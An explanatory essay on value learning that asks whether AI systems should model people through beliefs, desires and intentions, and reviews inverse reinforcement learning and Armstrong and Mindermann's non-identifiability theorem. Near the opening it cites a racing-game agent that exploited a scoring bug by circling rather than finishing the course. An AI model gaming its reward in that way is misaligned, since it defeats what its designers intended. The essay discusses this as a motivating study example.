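# Should AI systems that learn human values model people in terms of belief, desire and intention?

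## What does it mean for a machine to model a person's beliefs and desires?

Value learning is the branch of AI research that tries to make systems infer what people want from their behaviour, words or feedback, instead of having designers write it down. Writing it down tends to go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, mention a system that was rewarded for its score in the racing game CoastRunners and never finished the course, because it had found a bug that gave it points for crashing round in circles. Nate Soares had made the general point in *The value learning problem*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to the abstract in MIRI's *New report* (2015), a machine does what its program specifies, which may be a poor match for what people meant.

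Strict value learning means that a system learns how far a decision serves particular human values. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls implementations of this scarce and names a few. A related but looser method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is in daily use. People compare a language model's answers, a second model learns from the comparisons to score answers, and training pushes the language model towards answers that score well. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the scores such methods learn generally have no explicit link to any specific human value.

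Any of these systems needs a human model, the part, explicit or learned, that specifies how a person's inner states lead to their actions. Suppose a rater marks the second of two poems as better. The rater may like it more, or may have judged two hundred poems that day and stopped caring. The label is the same in both cases, so what the system infers about the rater's taste depends on its human model. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists drift over a long run of labels among the things that reward models usually leave out.

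### Belief, desire and intention

The oldest model of people is folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining and predicting what people do by their beliefs, desires and intentions. In a typical example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, Jay wants to avoid Sally and has just heard that she will be at tonight's party. Anyone who knows this will predict that Jay will stay home.

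*Belief* (Mandelbaum and Ballarini 2025) defines a belief as the attitude we have when we regard something as true. A desire is how a person wants the world to be. Philosophers distinguish the two by "direction of fit". A belief that does not match the world is false and should change, whereas a desire that does not match the world is unsatisfied, and the world would have to change to satisfy it.

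Beyond that, philosophers disagree about what desire is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) describes the most widely held theory, on which to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about. It also describes rival theories, which tie desire to pleasure, to seeing something as good, to attention or to a form of learning. The dispute matters for value learning because a system that infers desires from behaviour is in effect using the action-based theory, which has trouble with some cases. A nervous tennis player who believes that a certain serve will end in a double fault may serve that way without wanting to double-fault. There are also desires that no action could satisfy, such as the wish never to have been born.

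The action-based definition of desire refers to what a person believes. A desire produces behaviour only in combination with a belief, and many different combinations can explain the same behaviour. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) imagines Ben taking a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. Ben may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the can.

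An intention is a commitment to do something. The philosopher Michael Bratman argued that it is more than a combination of desires and beliefs, such as wanting coffee and believing that the café sells it, which was a common view in philosophy. People are "planning creatures", wrote Bratman (1984) in *Two Faces of Intention*, and they sometimes settle on one of two options that their desires and beliefs make equally attractive. Settling changes something about them, although neither option has become more appealing. Intentions are also held to a stricter standard of rationality than desires. Bratman could rationally want both to play basketball today and to finish his paper today, knowing that he could not do both, but it would be irrational for him to intend both.

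The commitment shows most clearly over time. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), Bratman considers a plan to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening. The plan poses the problem of how to get to the airport and rules out some solutions. He can't take the afternoon limousine, for example, because he also plans to meet an old friend then. He will normally not reconsider whether to fly, because deliberation takes time and other people, including his wife, are arranging their day around his arrival. Bratman treats this resistance to reconsideration as a defining feature of intention. Desire lacks this feature, since a person can want something more than anything else and still be deciding whether to do it.

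*The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything* (Sinhababu, 2013) defends the reduction of intention to belief and desire that Bratman attacked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) also describes a difficulty within Bratman's view. If having decided gives a person a new reason to act, then a foolish decision can justify itself. If it gives no new reason, Bratman seems to have shown only that sticking to decisions is a useful habit that is sometimes irrational.

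A man keeps walking to his usual café although he has just passed a slightly better one. He may prefer the usual café, or he may not have reconsidered where to go. A value learner that models him with beliefs and desires but no intentions has to attribute his persistence to his beliefs or desires, and will probably overestimate how much he likes the place. *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) gives one formal account of intention. It turns Bratman's roles for intention into a specification for artificial agents, with explicit conditions for dropping a goal.

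### Reward functions and planners

Machine learning divides a person up differently. Armstrong and Mindermann define three terms. A *policy*, π, is the full rule for what an agent does in each situation. A *reward function*, R, gives a numerical score to each situation and action, and represents what the person wants. A *planner*, p, turns a reward function into a policy, so that p(R) = π. The planner includes all of the person's rationality, biases and errors. This scheme doesn't represent beliefs separately, so if a person acts on a false belief, the mistake counts as part of the planner, as do forgetfulness and impatience.

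The standard choice of planner is a noisy but unbiased one. A *Boltzmann-rational* person picks each action with a probability that rises exponentially with its value:

P(action) ∝ exp(β × value)

Value here means the total reward the person can expect from the action, now and later. Lambert warns that writers on AI alignment also use "value" for a moral principle, and do not always say which they mean. β sets how reliably the person chooses the best action. At β = 0 all actions are equally likely, and as β grows the person comes closer to always choosing the best one. If two options differ in value by one point and β is 2.2, the odds are exp(2.2) to 1, or about 9 to 1, so the person takes the better option about nine times in ten.

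Errors of this kind are random and become rarer as more is at stake, but many human errors don't fit this pattern. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built planners that make systematic errors. Their simulated Alice sets off for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, which passes a doughnut shop, and she ends up in the doughnut shop. She discounts delayed rewards so steeply that she gives in to pleasures once they are near, and she does not foresee this. Beth has similar preferences and the same weakness but knows it, so she takes a longer route. Two people with similar reward functions can therefore have different policies.

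The choice of planner can reverse what a system concludes about a person's preferences. Evans and colleagues gave their model data on three outings by one agent, who chose the doughnut shop twice and the café once. The model put the probability that the agent preferred the café at 0.59. A model that didn't account for this kind of temptation inferred that the agent preferred doughnuts and treated the café visit as noise.

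### Working backwards from behaviour

A planner works out what a person will do from what the person wants, so a value learner has to reason in reverse, from behaviour to wants. *Inverse reinforcement learning* is the attempt to infer a reward function from observed behaviour, given an assumed planner. The computer scientist Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998 as determining the reward function that an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour and sensory inputs and a model of the environment.

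There is seldom a single answer. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show a world of just four states in which at least three quite different reward functions make sense of the same behaviour. Their remedy, in 2007, was to keep all the candidates and weigh them by Bayes' rule:

P(R | actions) ∝ P(actions | R) × P(R)

The last term, the prior, is how plausible each reward function was before anyone observed the person's actions. The middle term, the likelihood, is how probable those actions would be if that reward function were correct. The likelihood depends on the assumed planner, for which Ramachandran and Amir used the Boltzmann form.

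In the standard version the agent knows what state the world is in. *Inverse planning* drops that condition and asks which beliefs and desires, taken together, would make the observed actions sensible:

P(belief, desire | actions) ∝ P(actions | belief, desire) × P(belief, desire)

The name comes from *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009), which proposed inverse planning as a theory of how people understand each other. The likelihood is based on the paper's "principle of rationality", the assumption that people plan more or less rationally to reach their goals, given what they believe. The model in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) also infers what the person has perceived.

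Evans and colleagues' version describes a person's beliefs, utility function (their term for the reward function), type (whether the person discounts the future and whether the person foresees doing so), discount rate and noise level. It can therefore represent people who are wrong about the world or give in to temptation, but it does not include intention in Bratman's sense.

### The closed café

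A small example shows what including belief in the model does. A person leaves home and takes the road to a café, which is closed today. The observing system considers two desires, wanting coffee (prior probability 0.8) and wanting a walk (0.2). Under either desire, it gives the person an even chance of believing that the café is open. Someone who wants coffee takes this road with probability 0.9 if they think the café is open and 0.1 if they think it is closed. Someone who wants a walk takes it with probability 0.5, since any road will do. These are the choice probabilities of a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 2.2 for whom the road is one point better than the alternative, one point worse, or equally good.

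| The person wants | and believes the café is | Prior | Chance of taking this road | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| coffee | open | 0.40 | 0.9 | 0.36 |
| coffee | closed | 0.40 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| a walk | open | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| a walk | closed | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

The products add up to 0.50. The two coffee rows make up 0.40 of that, so the probability that the person wants coffee is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8, the same as before. It does not change because coffee drinkers, averaged over what they might believe, take this road half the time, and so do walkers. But the observation raises the probability that the person thinks the café is open from 0.5 to 0.82.

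If the system instead assumes that the person knows the café is closed, only the likelihoods 0.1 and 0.5 remain. Wanting coffee gets 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, wanting a walk gets 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10, and the probability of wanting coffee drops to 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44. A walk is now the more likely motive, even though the person's observed behavior is the same. An assistant that allows for false beliefs therefore has more reason to mention that the café is closed than one that rules them out.

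Suppose that by tomorrow the person has learned that the café is closed, and still wants the same thing as today. The version that allowed for error gives an 18% chance of seeing the person on this road again, compared with 32% for the version that did not.

The belief-desire version's conclusions still depend on its starting assumptions. If the system had started with a probability of 0.9 that the person thought the café was open, its final confidence about the coffee would have been 87%. Evans and colleagues found the same dependence in a simulated town where the noodle shop is closed. If the agent strongly believes that the shop is open, its path suggests that it likes noodles. If it does not believe this, the path gives no evidence about whether it likes them.

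### A model that only predicts

The alternative is a *predictive model*, a human model trained only to forecast behaviour, with no part reserved for beliefs or desires. Given enough morning observations of that street, it would correctly learn that about half of such people take the road to the café, without needing to represent coffee. Its internal workings might come to track something like a person's beliefs, but nobody would have designed or labelled the part that does so.

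A predictive model does not depend on people being roughly rational, or on Bratman being right about intention, so it cannot go wrong by building in a mistaken view of either. It can also do very well where data are plentiful. De Font-Reaulx, who favours the belief-desire approach, grants that Spotify successfully uses population data and past listening to predict which unfamiliar bands a listener will like. Given records of enough people who had heard that the café was closed, a predictive model could also forecast how people react to that news.

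De Font-Reaulx worries about cases where there is no record of relevant behavior. He is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, would not want a scorpion in the bedroom tonight. He inferred this from other things the cousin surely values, such as health, rather than from watching the cousin deal with scorpions. He argues that statistical methods have little data to work with when an outcome is new or highly personal, as the effects of a new technology may be.

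A model could predict everything a person does and still miss what they value. Evans and colleagues describe, for example, someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. *What is ambitious value learning?* distinguishes imitating people from learning what they care about. Imitation can at best match what people already do, while learning what they care about might let a system do better for them than they do for themselves. To do better, the system needs some account of which actions are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that even perfect knowledge of a person's policy does not provide that account.

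A machine with variables for belief and desire models a person's beliefs and desires only if what goes into those variables is roughly true of people. Eliminativist philosophers hold that beliefs and desires, as folk psychology describes them, do not exist. Daniel Dennett took the milder view that treating something as a rational agent can be justified by how well doing so predicts its behavior. Psychologists disagree about how much people use these categories to understand one another.

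Which human model should a value learner use, and for what purpose? The purpose could be to forecast what a crowd will do tomorrow, to work out what would help the person on the road to the café, or to give a human supervisor something to read and correct when the system has misunderstood that person.

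## Why does predicting what people do not reveal what they want?

Armstrong and Mindermann begin with a perfect predictive model, one that correctly forecasts what a person would do in every possible situation, including situations that will never arise. This learner has the person's entire policy and the environment's response to every action, so further observation would add nothing. It must still split the policy into a reward function and a planner. They call a planner–reward pair *compatible* with a policy if the planner, applied to that reward function, outputs exactly that policy. Every policy has an enormous number of compatible pairs, and their reward functions imply different things about what the person wants.

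### Any reward function fits any behaviour

Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that outputs π no matter which reward function it receives. For example, a man who plays the piano every evening may love the piano, hate it, or care only about something unrelated to it. In each case, some planner would have him play every evening.

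Economists who estimate preferences from sequences of choices have long known a milder form of this problem. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an analyst can always use the logarithm of an action's probability as its reward. If a driver takes the coast road on 90% of trips and the inland road on 10%, the rewards are ln 0.9 ≈ −0.11 and ln 0.1 ≈ −2.30. A Boltzmann-rational driver with β = 1 and those rewards will split the trips 90 to 10, which fits the data perfectly. But if the driver takes the coast road to reach a restaurant at the far end, this reward function assigns the restaurant's value to the road, and it will still predict the coast road after the restaurant moves inland.

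Beliefs and constraints can end up in the reward function in the same way. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, warns that this can happen when a model leaves out part of a person's situation. If a commuter doesn't take the tram because there is no stop nearby, a model with no variable for stops will record a dislike of trams.

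In principle, experiments can resolve the restaurant case. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof by Cao and colleagues that an observer can identify an agent's rewards, apart from a constant, by watching the same agent act in two environments that work differently enough. For example, an experimenter could move the restaurant and see where the driver goes. This method requires the observer to know how the driver turns wants into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann drop that assumption. Observing more environments then doesn't help, because a planner that ignores rewards can also output whatever the driver does in each new environment.

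The gap also shows up in Bayes' rule. The likelihood of a policy, given a reward function, is a sum over planners:

P(π | R) = Σₚ P(π | R, p) × P(p)

This sum cannot be computed without P(p), the prior probability of each planner. Armstrong and Mindermann regard this as an instance of David Hume's argument that one cannot derive what ought to be from what is.

### What a wrong guess can cost

An assistant that does not know the reward function might look for a cautious policy that does tolerably well whatever the person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show how little caution can achieve. The *regret* of a policy is the amount by which it falls short of the best one:

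Regret(π, R) = V(best policy for R) − V(π)

V is a policy's expected total reward under R. According to the theorem, for every policy there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function.

Let M be the gap between the best and worst policies under the reward function where that gap is widest. If the assistant's policy falls short of the best by x, it is M − x better than the worst. Reversing the sign of every reward makes the worst policy the best, so the assistant's policy now falls short by M − x. The two shortfalls add up to M, so at least one of them is M/2 or more.

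If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and an assistant chooses once between two actions, its largest possible regret is 2. Choosing by coin toss limits its expected regret to at most 1, and no other policy can guarantee less.

This is a worst case, and the reward function that produces it may be absurd. We can rule out many reward functions by assuming that people generally like food and dislike pain, but that is an assumption about what people want, and it does not come from the policy.

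### The simplest explanations are the empty ones

Such results, called no-free-lunch theorems, are common in machine learning. Researchers usually get around them with Occam's razor, the assumption that simpler hypotheses are more probable, which lets a learner discard silly explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this doesn't work here, because some of the silliest explanations are also among the simplest.

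Suppose a person's policy is to buy a lottery ticket in the shop and skip the seatbelt in the car. Most people would say this person wants money and wants to stay alive, but misjudges the odds in both cases. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three other pairings of what the person wants with how they choose, which they call degenerate.

| Pair | Reward for buying the ticket and for skipping the belt | Reward for doing otherwise | How the planner chooses | What an assistant maximising this reward would do |
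|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent planner, zero reward | 0 | 0 | It buys and skips, whatever the rewards are | Anything at all |
| Greedy planner, the policy's own reward | 1 | 0 | It takes the action with the highest immediate reward | Buy more tickets and remove the belts |
| Anti-greedy planner, the same reward negated | −1 | 0 | It takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | Hide the tickets and lock the belt |

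Three different readings of the person predict the two actions without error. In the indifferent reading, the person wants nothing and acts from pure habit. In the greedy reading, the person is perfectly rational and loves tickets and driving without a seat belt for their own sake. In the anti-greedy reading, the person hates both and always chooses the available option they hate most.

The anti-greedy pair looks sensible in this example only because both habits are probably mistakes. If the person also eats lunch when hungry, the pair implies that they hate lunch, so the assistant would take it away.

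Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of an object. A short program can recover the policy from any compatible pair by applying the planner to the reward function, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. Each degenerate pair adds only a few lines to the policy, such as "give 1 point for doing what the policy does".

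Suppose, for illustration, that the shortest program for a person's policy is 1,000,000 bits long, and that converting between a policy and a pair, in either direction, adds at most 200 bits. Then every compatible pair needs at least 999,800 bits, while the degenerate pairs need at most 1,000,200. If the sensible reading needs 1,005,000 bits, and the prior halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit, the learner will assign the sensible reading a probability at least 2⁴⁸⁰⁰ times lower than that of any degenerate pair.

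### The choice of programming language

A program's length depends on the language it is written in. One could design a language in which the single character "0" stands for the sensible pair and every other pair takes pages of code. In that language, Occam's razor picks out the sensible pair and the theorem fails. Switching between any two languages changes the length of the shortest program by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large.

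Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their claim to "reasonable" languages. They list the few operations that turn any compatible pair into a degenerate one, such as negating a function or searching for the action with the highest reward, and call a language reasonable if these operations add only a little to a program's length. They acknowledge that defining a reasonable language in general is an old open problem. The restriction still seems mild, because a short loop is enough to search for a maximum in ordinary programming languages, and designing the language in which "0" means the sensible pair would require already knowing that pair.

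Other measures of simplicity do not help much. A measure that counts running time would penalise the greedy pair, because its planner has to run the policy once for every action it considers. But Armstrong and Mindermann answer that if planners can read the code of a reward function, a slightly longer planner can recognise the trick and run the policy just once. The indifferent pair already runs about as fast as the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but not mixtures of them, such as one that describes the same person as acting from habit in the shop and from a love of danger in the car.

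*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) examines the related question of how far behaviour narrows down the reward function under a given model of the person. Its main analysis allows for every possible reward function. Its conclusions remain largely the same when it adds prior knowledge about the true reward or about which rewards a learning algorithm tends to produce.

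### How much of this is proof?

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that, for reasonable languages, the degenerate pairs are close to the minimum length. They only conjecture that the sensible pair is longer.

Their evidence for it is what a sensible pair would have to contain. In anchoring, for example, an irrelevant number shifts people's judgements. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A sensible planner has to specify how strong this effect is in each person, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. It also has to count anchoring as an error, and people's verdicts about what counts as an error vary. Slovic and Tversky (1974) studied the Allais paradox, a puzzle about gambles, and found that people disagreed about which choices were rational. Some changed their minds after hearing an argument. So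 a sensible pair has to include many verdicts that are not in the policy. The degenerate pairs need hardly any, because the person never makes a mistake on the indifferent and greedy readings, and makes the same mistake at every step on the anti-greedy reading.

This argument has a gap, because the sensible pair could be very long and still be the shortest way to generate the policy if human brains produce behaviour by combining wants with a flawed way of pursuing them. Armstrong and Mindermann also count the failure of philosophers and economists to find such a pair as evidence. But nobody has written down a person's complete policy either, so that failure is weak evidence about whether the pair is longer than the policy.

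Even if the gap favours the sensible pair, simplicity is not enough to identify it. Negating both halves of any pair gives a new pair, (−p, −R), with the same policy and almost the same length, since it differs only by a couple of minus signs. If the original pair describes a person who wants company and health and pursues them imperfectly, the negated pair describes the same person as wanting loneliness and illness and being very bad at getting them. This part of the result doesn't depend on the conjecture, and it is the most worrying part for an assistant that acts on what it infers.

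### Too rational or too free

Designers of practical value learners pick a family of human models and fit it to data, rather than searching through all possible planners. Charlie Steiner describes a dilemma in picking the family.

A model that assumes people are perfectly rational gives them definite values, but it treats every mistake they make as an expression of those values. It implies that people who buy lottery tickets and drive without seatbelts value the tickets and the beltless driving, and that a good future would preserve both. It also implies that if humanity fails to take the best action to ensure its own survival, survival doesn't matter much to humanity. A model that allows people to be lazy, biased or bad at foreseeing consequences avoids these conclusions. But each allowance adds another way to explain an action without reference to values, which makes the values less determinate.

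Adding noise to the model does not remove the dilemma. In a Boltzmann-rational model with β = 2.2, a one-point advantage again means odds of 9 to 1. Suppose the model starts with even odds on two hypotheses, that the driver prefers the belt by one point and that the driver prefers no belt by one point. After one trip without the belt, the odds are 9 to 1 in favour of preferring no belt. After ten such trips they are 9¹⁰ to 1, or about 3.5 billion to 1. Because the model assumes that errors are independent, it counts an error repeated every day as strong evidence of a preference.

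The model could also allow for drivers who never think of the belt and so skip it whatever they want. If it starts with a 10% chance that this driver is one of them, the ten trips favour a preference for no belt by only about 4 to 1. If it starts with a 50% chance, they favour it by 1.35 to 1, which is almost no evidence. The conclusion therefore depends on P(p), the prior over planners, and the designer can't work out from the trips which prior to use.

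Theorists have begun to work out what an observer can learn about a person's preferences under intermediate assumptions. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies someone who is still finding out how to act well. If the person is a "no-regret" learner, whose average shortfall from the best course shrinks towards zero over time, the observer can in general learn only which action they prefer in each state. The observer cannot tell whether the person finds the second-best option nearly as good or terrible. If the person is Boltzmann-rational, the observer can estimate the whole reward function, with an error that depends on how often the person visits each state. But a perfectly Boltzmann-rational person would have to know the exact value of every action, which is a strange assumption about someone who is still learning.

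Steiner doubts that any model of people will reveal their values just because it predicts their behavior well, and suggests that designers may have to deliberately train systems to think of people the way people do.

### Looking inside the person

A brain scan, or some future map of every neuron, would give a value learner much more to work with than behaviour alone. Armstrong's *Learning human preferences* considers how much this would help, and distinguishes three levels of knowledge about an agent. *Black-box* knowledge is knowledge of the agent's policy, meaning what it does in every situation. *White-box* knowledge covers the algorithm that produces the behaviour, including its modules and the connections between them. *Structured white-box* knowledge also includes what the modules mean, for instance that one holds the agent's beliefs and another its preferences.

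Many algorithms can produce the same behaviour, so knowing how a system behaves (black-box knowledge) doesn't determine which algorithm it runs (white-box knowledge). Armstrong thinks simplicity helps a great deal in choosing among the possible algorithms. One could explain the planets' motions by saying that angels push them exactly as general relativity predicts, but there are good reasons to leave out the angels. The step from white-box to structured white-box knowledge, which adds labels to the parts of the algorithm, is different because two sets of labels can fit the same algorithm equally well.

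Armstrong's example is an agent with three modules. Observations flow into a belief module and a preference module, and both send their output to an action selector. If someone erases the labels, the belief and preference modules occupy matching places in the diagram, so one can swap their names, or give them any other names, and keep the same structure. One can also redraw the boundaries. The belief and preference modules can shrink until they only pass information along, while the action selector grows to take in the rest of the agent. This version is simpler than the sensible one, since nobody has to specify where one module ends and the next begins. It is almost the same as the indifferent planner with its zero reward. If the preference module grows instead, and the action selector shrinks to a small part of the agent, the result is the greedy or the anti-greedy pair.

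An appendix to Armstrong and Mindermann's paper describes an action that could come from either of two combinations of desire and belief. Alice is playing poker against Bob. She holds two kings, and the shared cards give her a full house, a very strong hand. Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, but he has been betting confidently. Alice calls his bet. She may want the money and believe, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win and believe, based on his confidence, that he will.

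The two explanations give her opposite beliefs about who will win and opposite desires about who should, so they predict the same choices. Her decision procedure would distinguish them. In one version she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half, and in the other she estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. But a reader of the procedure can tell which version it is only by trusting that a variable with a name like "chance of winning" really stands for that, and neurons have no variable names.

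Armstrong's remedy is to add assumptions about what beliefs and preferences are like. For example, preferences generally change more slowly than beliefs, so observations should affect the preference module less. Other assumptions are that a red face and shouting indicate anger, and that sudden changes in what someone wants tend to come with a personal crisis. Each assumption rules out some of the silly labellings, and with enough of them only something that is clearly a preference would fit the label. Armstrong insists that people must supply these assumptions, because observation alone yields at most white-box knowledge.

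### Would a learner find preferences by itself?

The main objection to this appears in the comments on Armstrong's post. Good programmers divide a program into modules to make it shorter. They write a routine once and call it wherever they need it, instead of repeating the code each time. Marking the boundaries between modules adds little length by comparison. So if people really have preferences, a learner that looks for short descriptions should end up with a module for them, even if no one specified one.

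The commenter gives the example of a hockey match in which the teams switch ends at the start of the second period. A description that separates what each team wants from how it skates and passes can handle the switch by changing one item, the end where each team wants to score. Without that separation, the description has to account for the reversal player by player. Assuming that agents have preferences also helps people predict how others will change their plans when they hear news, and it should help an AI system for the same reason.

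In reply, Armstrong doubts that the division that gives the shortest descriptions also best separates preferences from everything else. People find it natural to divide an agent into beliefs and desires because they have a theory of mind, and a different division might be simpler for a system without one. Armstrong concedes that the division into beliefs and desires might be simple for such a system too, and calls for empirical work.

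The objection gives strong reason to think a learner can find the right modules, but much weaker reason to think it can label them correctly. In the hockey case, a learner that favors short descriptions would very likely find a switch that flips between periods. But the switch could be a desire to get the puck into the net on the left or a belief that the net on the left belongs to the other team, and it predicts the players' behavior equally well under either label. A hockey fan knows that the players' aim has stayed the same and that the facts about the nets have changed. Even if the learner finds an excellent set of modules, someone may still have to specify which of them an assistant should serve and which it should correct.

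Another commenter, writing under Armstrong's *Anthropomorphisation vs value learning*, thinks it might be quite easy to teach a system what wanting is. A new factory worker who hears a colleague say that the big machine is "flooping again", and sees her whack it, will after enough repetitions have a fair idea of what flooping is, though some cases would stay unclear. A system could learn a workable concept of wanting in the same way, from labelled examples of people who want to take a walk or braid their hair. Armstrong answers that doorknobs exist in the world, whereas goals are interpretations that people place on an agent, so two very different interpretations can be equally valid.

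The two positions are closer than they sound, and the commenter does not claim to contradict the theorem. Labelled examples are what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, meaning an assumption about preferences or errors that observation alone cannot supply. To label an example, someone has to decide that the man at the bus stop wants to catch the bus and is not, say, there to look at the shelter. It is still unclear how many such decisions a system needs.

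### An optimistic and a pessimistic scenario

Armstrong's (2020) companion post, also titled *Learning human preferences*, describes two ways this could turn out. In the optimistic scenario, a small set of labelled examples is enough, such as the statements that anchoring is a bias or that people are at least weakly rational. These examples give the system a rough idea of what preferences, beliefs and biases are. It can then learn from psychology papers, encyclopedias and novels, where people have written a great deal about what they want and how they go wrong.

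Without the rough idea, this literature is only more behaviour. A system that models everyone as perfectly rational can treat all of it as speech that serves the speaker's purposes, like a dishonest politician's promises. From a paper on cognitive bias, it would conclude only that its author tends to write such papers. Similarly, when a driver says "I really should wear my belt", the sentence helps a system learn what the driver wants only if the system already has some reason to treat it as a report of those wants.

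In the pessimistic scenario, some biases are closer to preferences than they are to other biases. Armstrong argues that anchoring is formally very close to a taste. A person who pays more for an object after seeing a high number resembles a person who pays more for chocolate that tastes better. Racial bias, hindsight bias and the illusion of control, meanwhile, have little in common with anchoring or with one another. The brain also uses the same parts for different purposes. A moral concern for purity, for example, draws on the emotion of disgust. If biases and preferences overlap in this way, a handful of labelled examples will not show where the boundary between them lies. The system will sort those examples correctly and then go wrong on unlabelled cases. More intelligence would not fix this, just as it would not help an image classifier whose labels leave the hard cases ambiguous.

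Language models fit part of the optimistic scenario. They learn from an enormous quantity of human writing and use words such as "want" and "mistake" much as people do, which makes it hard to argue that a machine could not acquire these ordinary concepts. Their use of the words is weaker evidence about the cases that worry Armstrong, where people themselves disagree about whether something is a taste or an error.

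A second source of evidence may reduce the number of assumptions needed. In a comment on Armstrong's post, Sammy Martin proposes comparing what people do with what they approve of. Suppose someone doesn't wear a seat belt but approves when others do. If their wants and beliefs are the same when they act as when they approve, the difference must come from bias. Martin notes that people discount the future more in what they do than in what they say they prefer. The method still needs a rule about which of the two to trust. Approval is usually the better guide to what a smoker wants, but probably not for someone who praises opera in company and never listens to it at home. Martin agrees that some labelling would still be needed.

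### Which assumptions would be enough?

People constantly judge each other's wants and mistakes, and their judgments often agree. Since the theorem applies to human observers too, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions they did not learn from observation. In *Anthropomorphisation vs value learning*, Armstrong traces these assumptions to a theory of mind that varies little between people. The same faculty leads people to see motives in the wind and the stock market, which suggests that it is a product of human evolution rather than pure logic. Humans and an alien species would probably misread each other, however much data they had.

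Different kinds of assumptions can make it possible to infer rewards from behaviour. Rawat and Rust describe a common one in economics, the *anchor action*, where the analyst assumes that the reward for one action in each situation is known. In a world of two situations with two actions each, there are four rewards to find, but the behaviour supplies only two independent numbers. Fixing one reward in each situation leaves two unknowns, and a Boltzmann-style model can solve for them if the analyst also knows the person's beliefs and discount rate. The analyst can't tell from the data whether the anchor is right, because the model fits the behaviour perfectly either way. With a wrong anchor, however, the inferred rewards are false and predictions for a changed environment may fail.

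Assuming what people want can also let us infer what they believe. Rawat and Rust cite a 2025 study by Anderson and colleagues that uses the direction of professional tennis players' serves to infer how the players think each direction affects their chance of winning. The inference is possible because the study assumes that servers care only about winning the game and restricts the form their beliefs can take. The assumption about wants is plausible for professionals in a match, but would be much less so for a father playing against his seven-year-old.

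*Future directions for ambitious value learning* mentions that the assumption could also be about the internal structure of the planner, which for people means looking inside the brain, or about the relation between behaviour and preferences.

Even when an AI system knows what a person wants at each moment, someone may still have to decide which of those wants should count. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) studies people whose wants change, partly because of what the AI system does. It compares two cases with the same formal structure. It seems right to respect the wishes Diana has when energised and the wishes Bob has in his natural state, but no single objective gives the intuitively right answer for both. The paper adds that this is partly because the formal description leaves out details, and that a richer description might distinguish the two cases.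 Someone would still have to decide which details matter.

The reward function is also an assumption. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) notes that AI researchers commonly define human values as preferences, sometimes only implicitly, under the name of reward or utility. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, which works within that framework, shows that a value learner needs some normative assumption, but not that the assumption has to come from folk psychology. An anchor action assumes nothing about intentions, and an assumption about brain circuits might not mention beliefs or desires. A designer who models people in terms of belief and desire needs a further reason, either that people really have beliefs and desires or that describing them this way works.

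## Does the intentional stance justify building belief and desire in?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that these two reasons largely coincide. In his view, people really do have beliefs and desires, and this is true because assuming it lets us predict them so well. If he was right, a designer can build belief and desire into a value learner without waiting for neuroscientists to find either in the brain. But Dennett was mostly concerned with human observers, who have no better way of predicting each other, while a machine may have one.

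### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Dennett developed the idea from *Intentional Systems* (1971) onwards, often using the example of a chess computer. He called the different ways of predicting its next move "stances".

From the *physical stance*, one predicts the computer's move by using the laws of physics to trace electrical events through its circuits. This is possible in principle but hopeless in practice. From the *design stance*, one assumes that the computer will do what its designers built it to do. Someone who knows the program can work out the move without knowing anything about chips, as long as nothing breaks. From the *intentional stance*, one treats the computer as a rational player that knows the position and wants to win, and predicts that it will make a good move.

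Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, gives a procedure for taking the intentional stance towards anything. The observer treats the object as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. By default, the observer assumes that it believes every truth that its experience has made available and that matters to its interests. For example, a man sitting in a room knows who else is there, but probably not the ratio of people in spectacles to people in trousers. A false belief needs a special explanation, such as a mistaken report from a normally reliable friend. The default desires include survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain. The observer starts by assuming perfect rationality and "revises downward as circumstances dictate".

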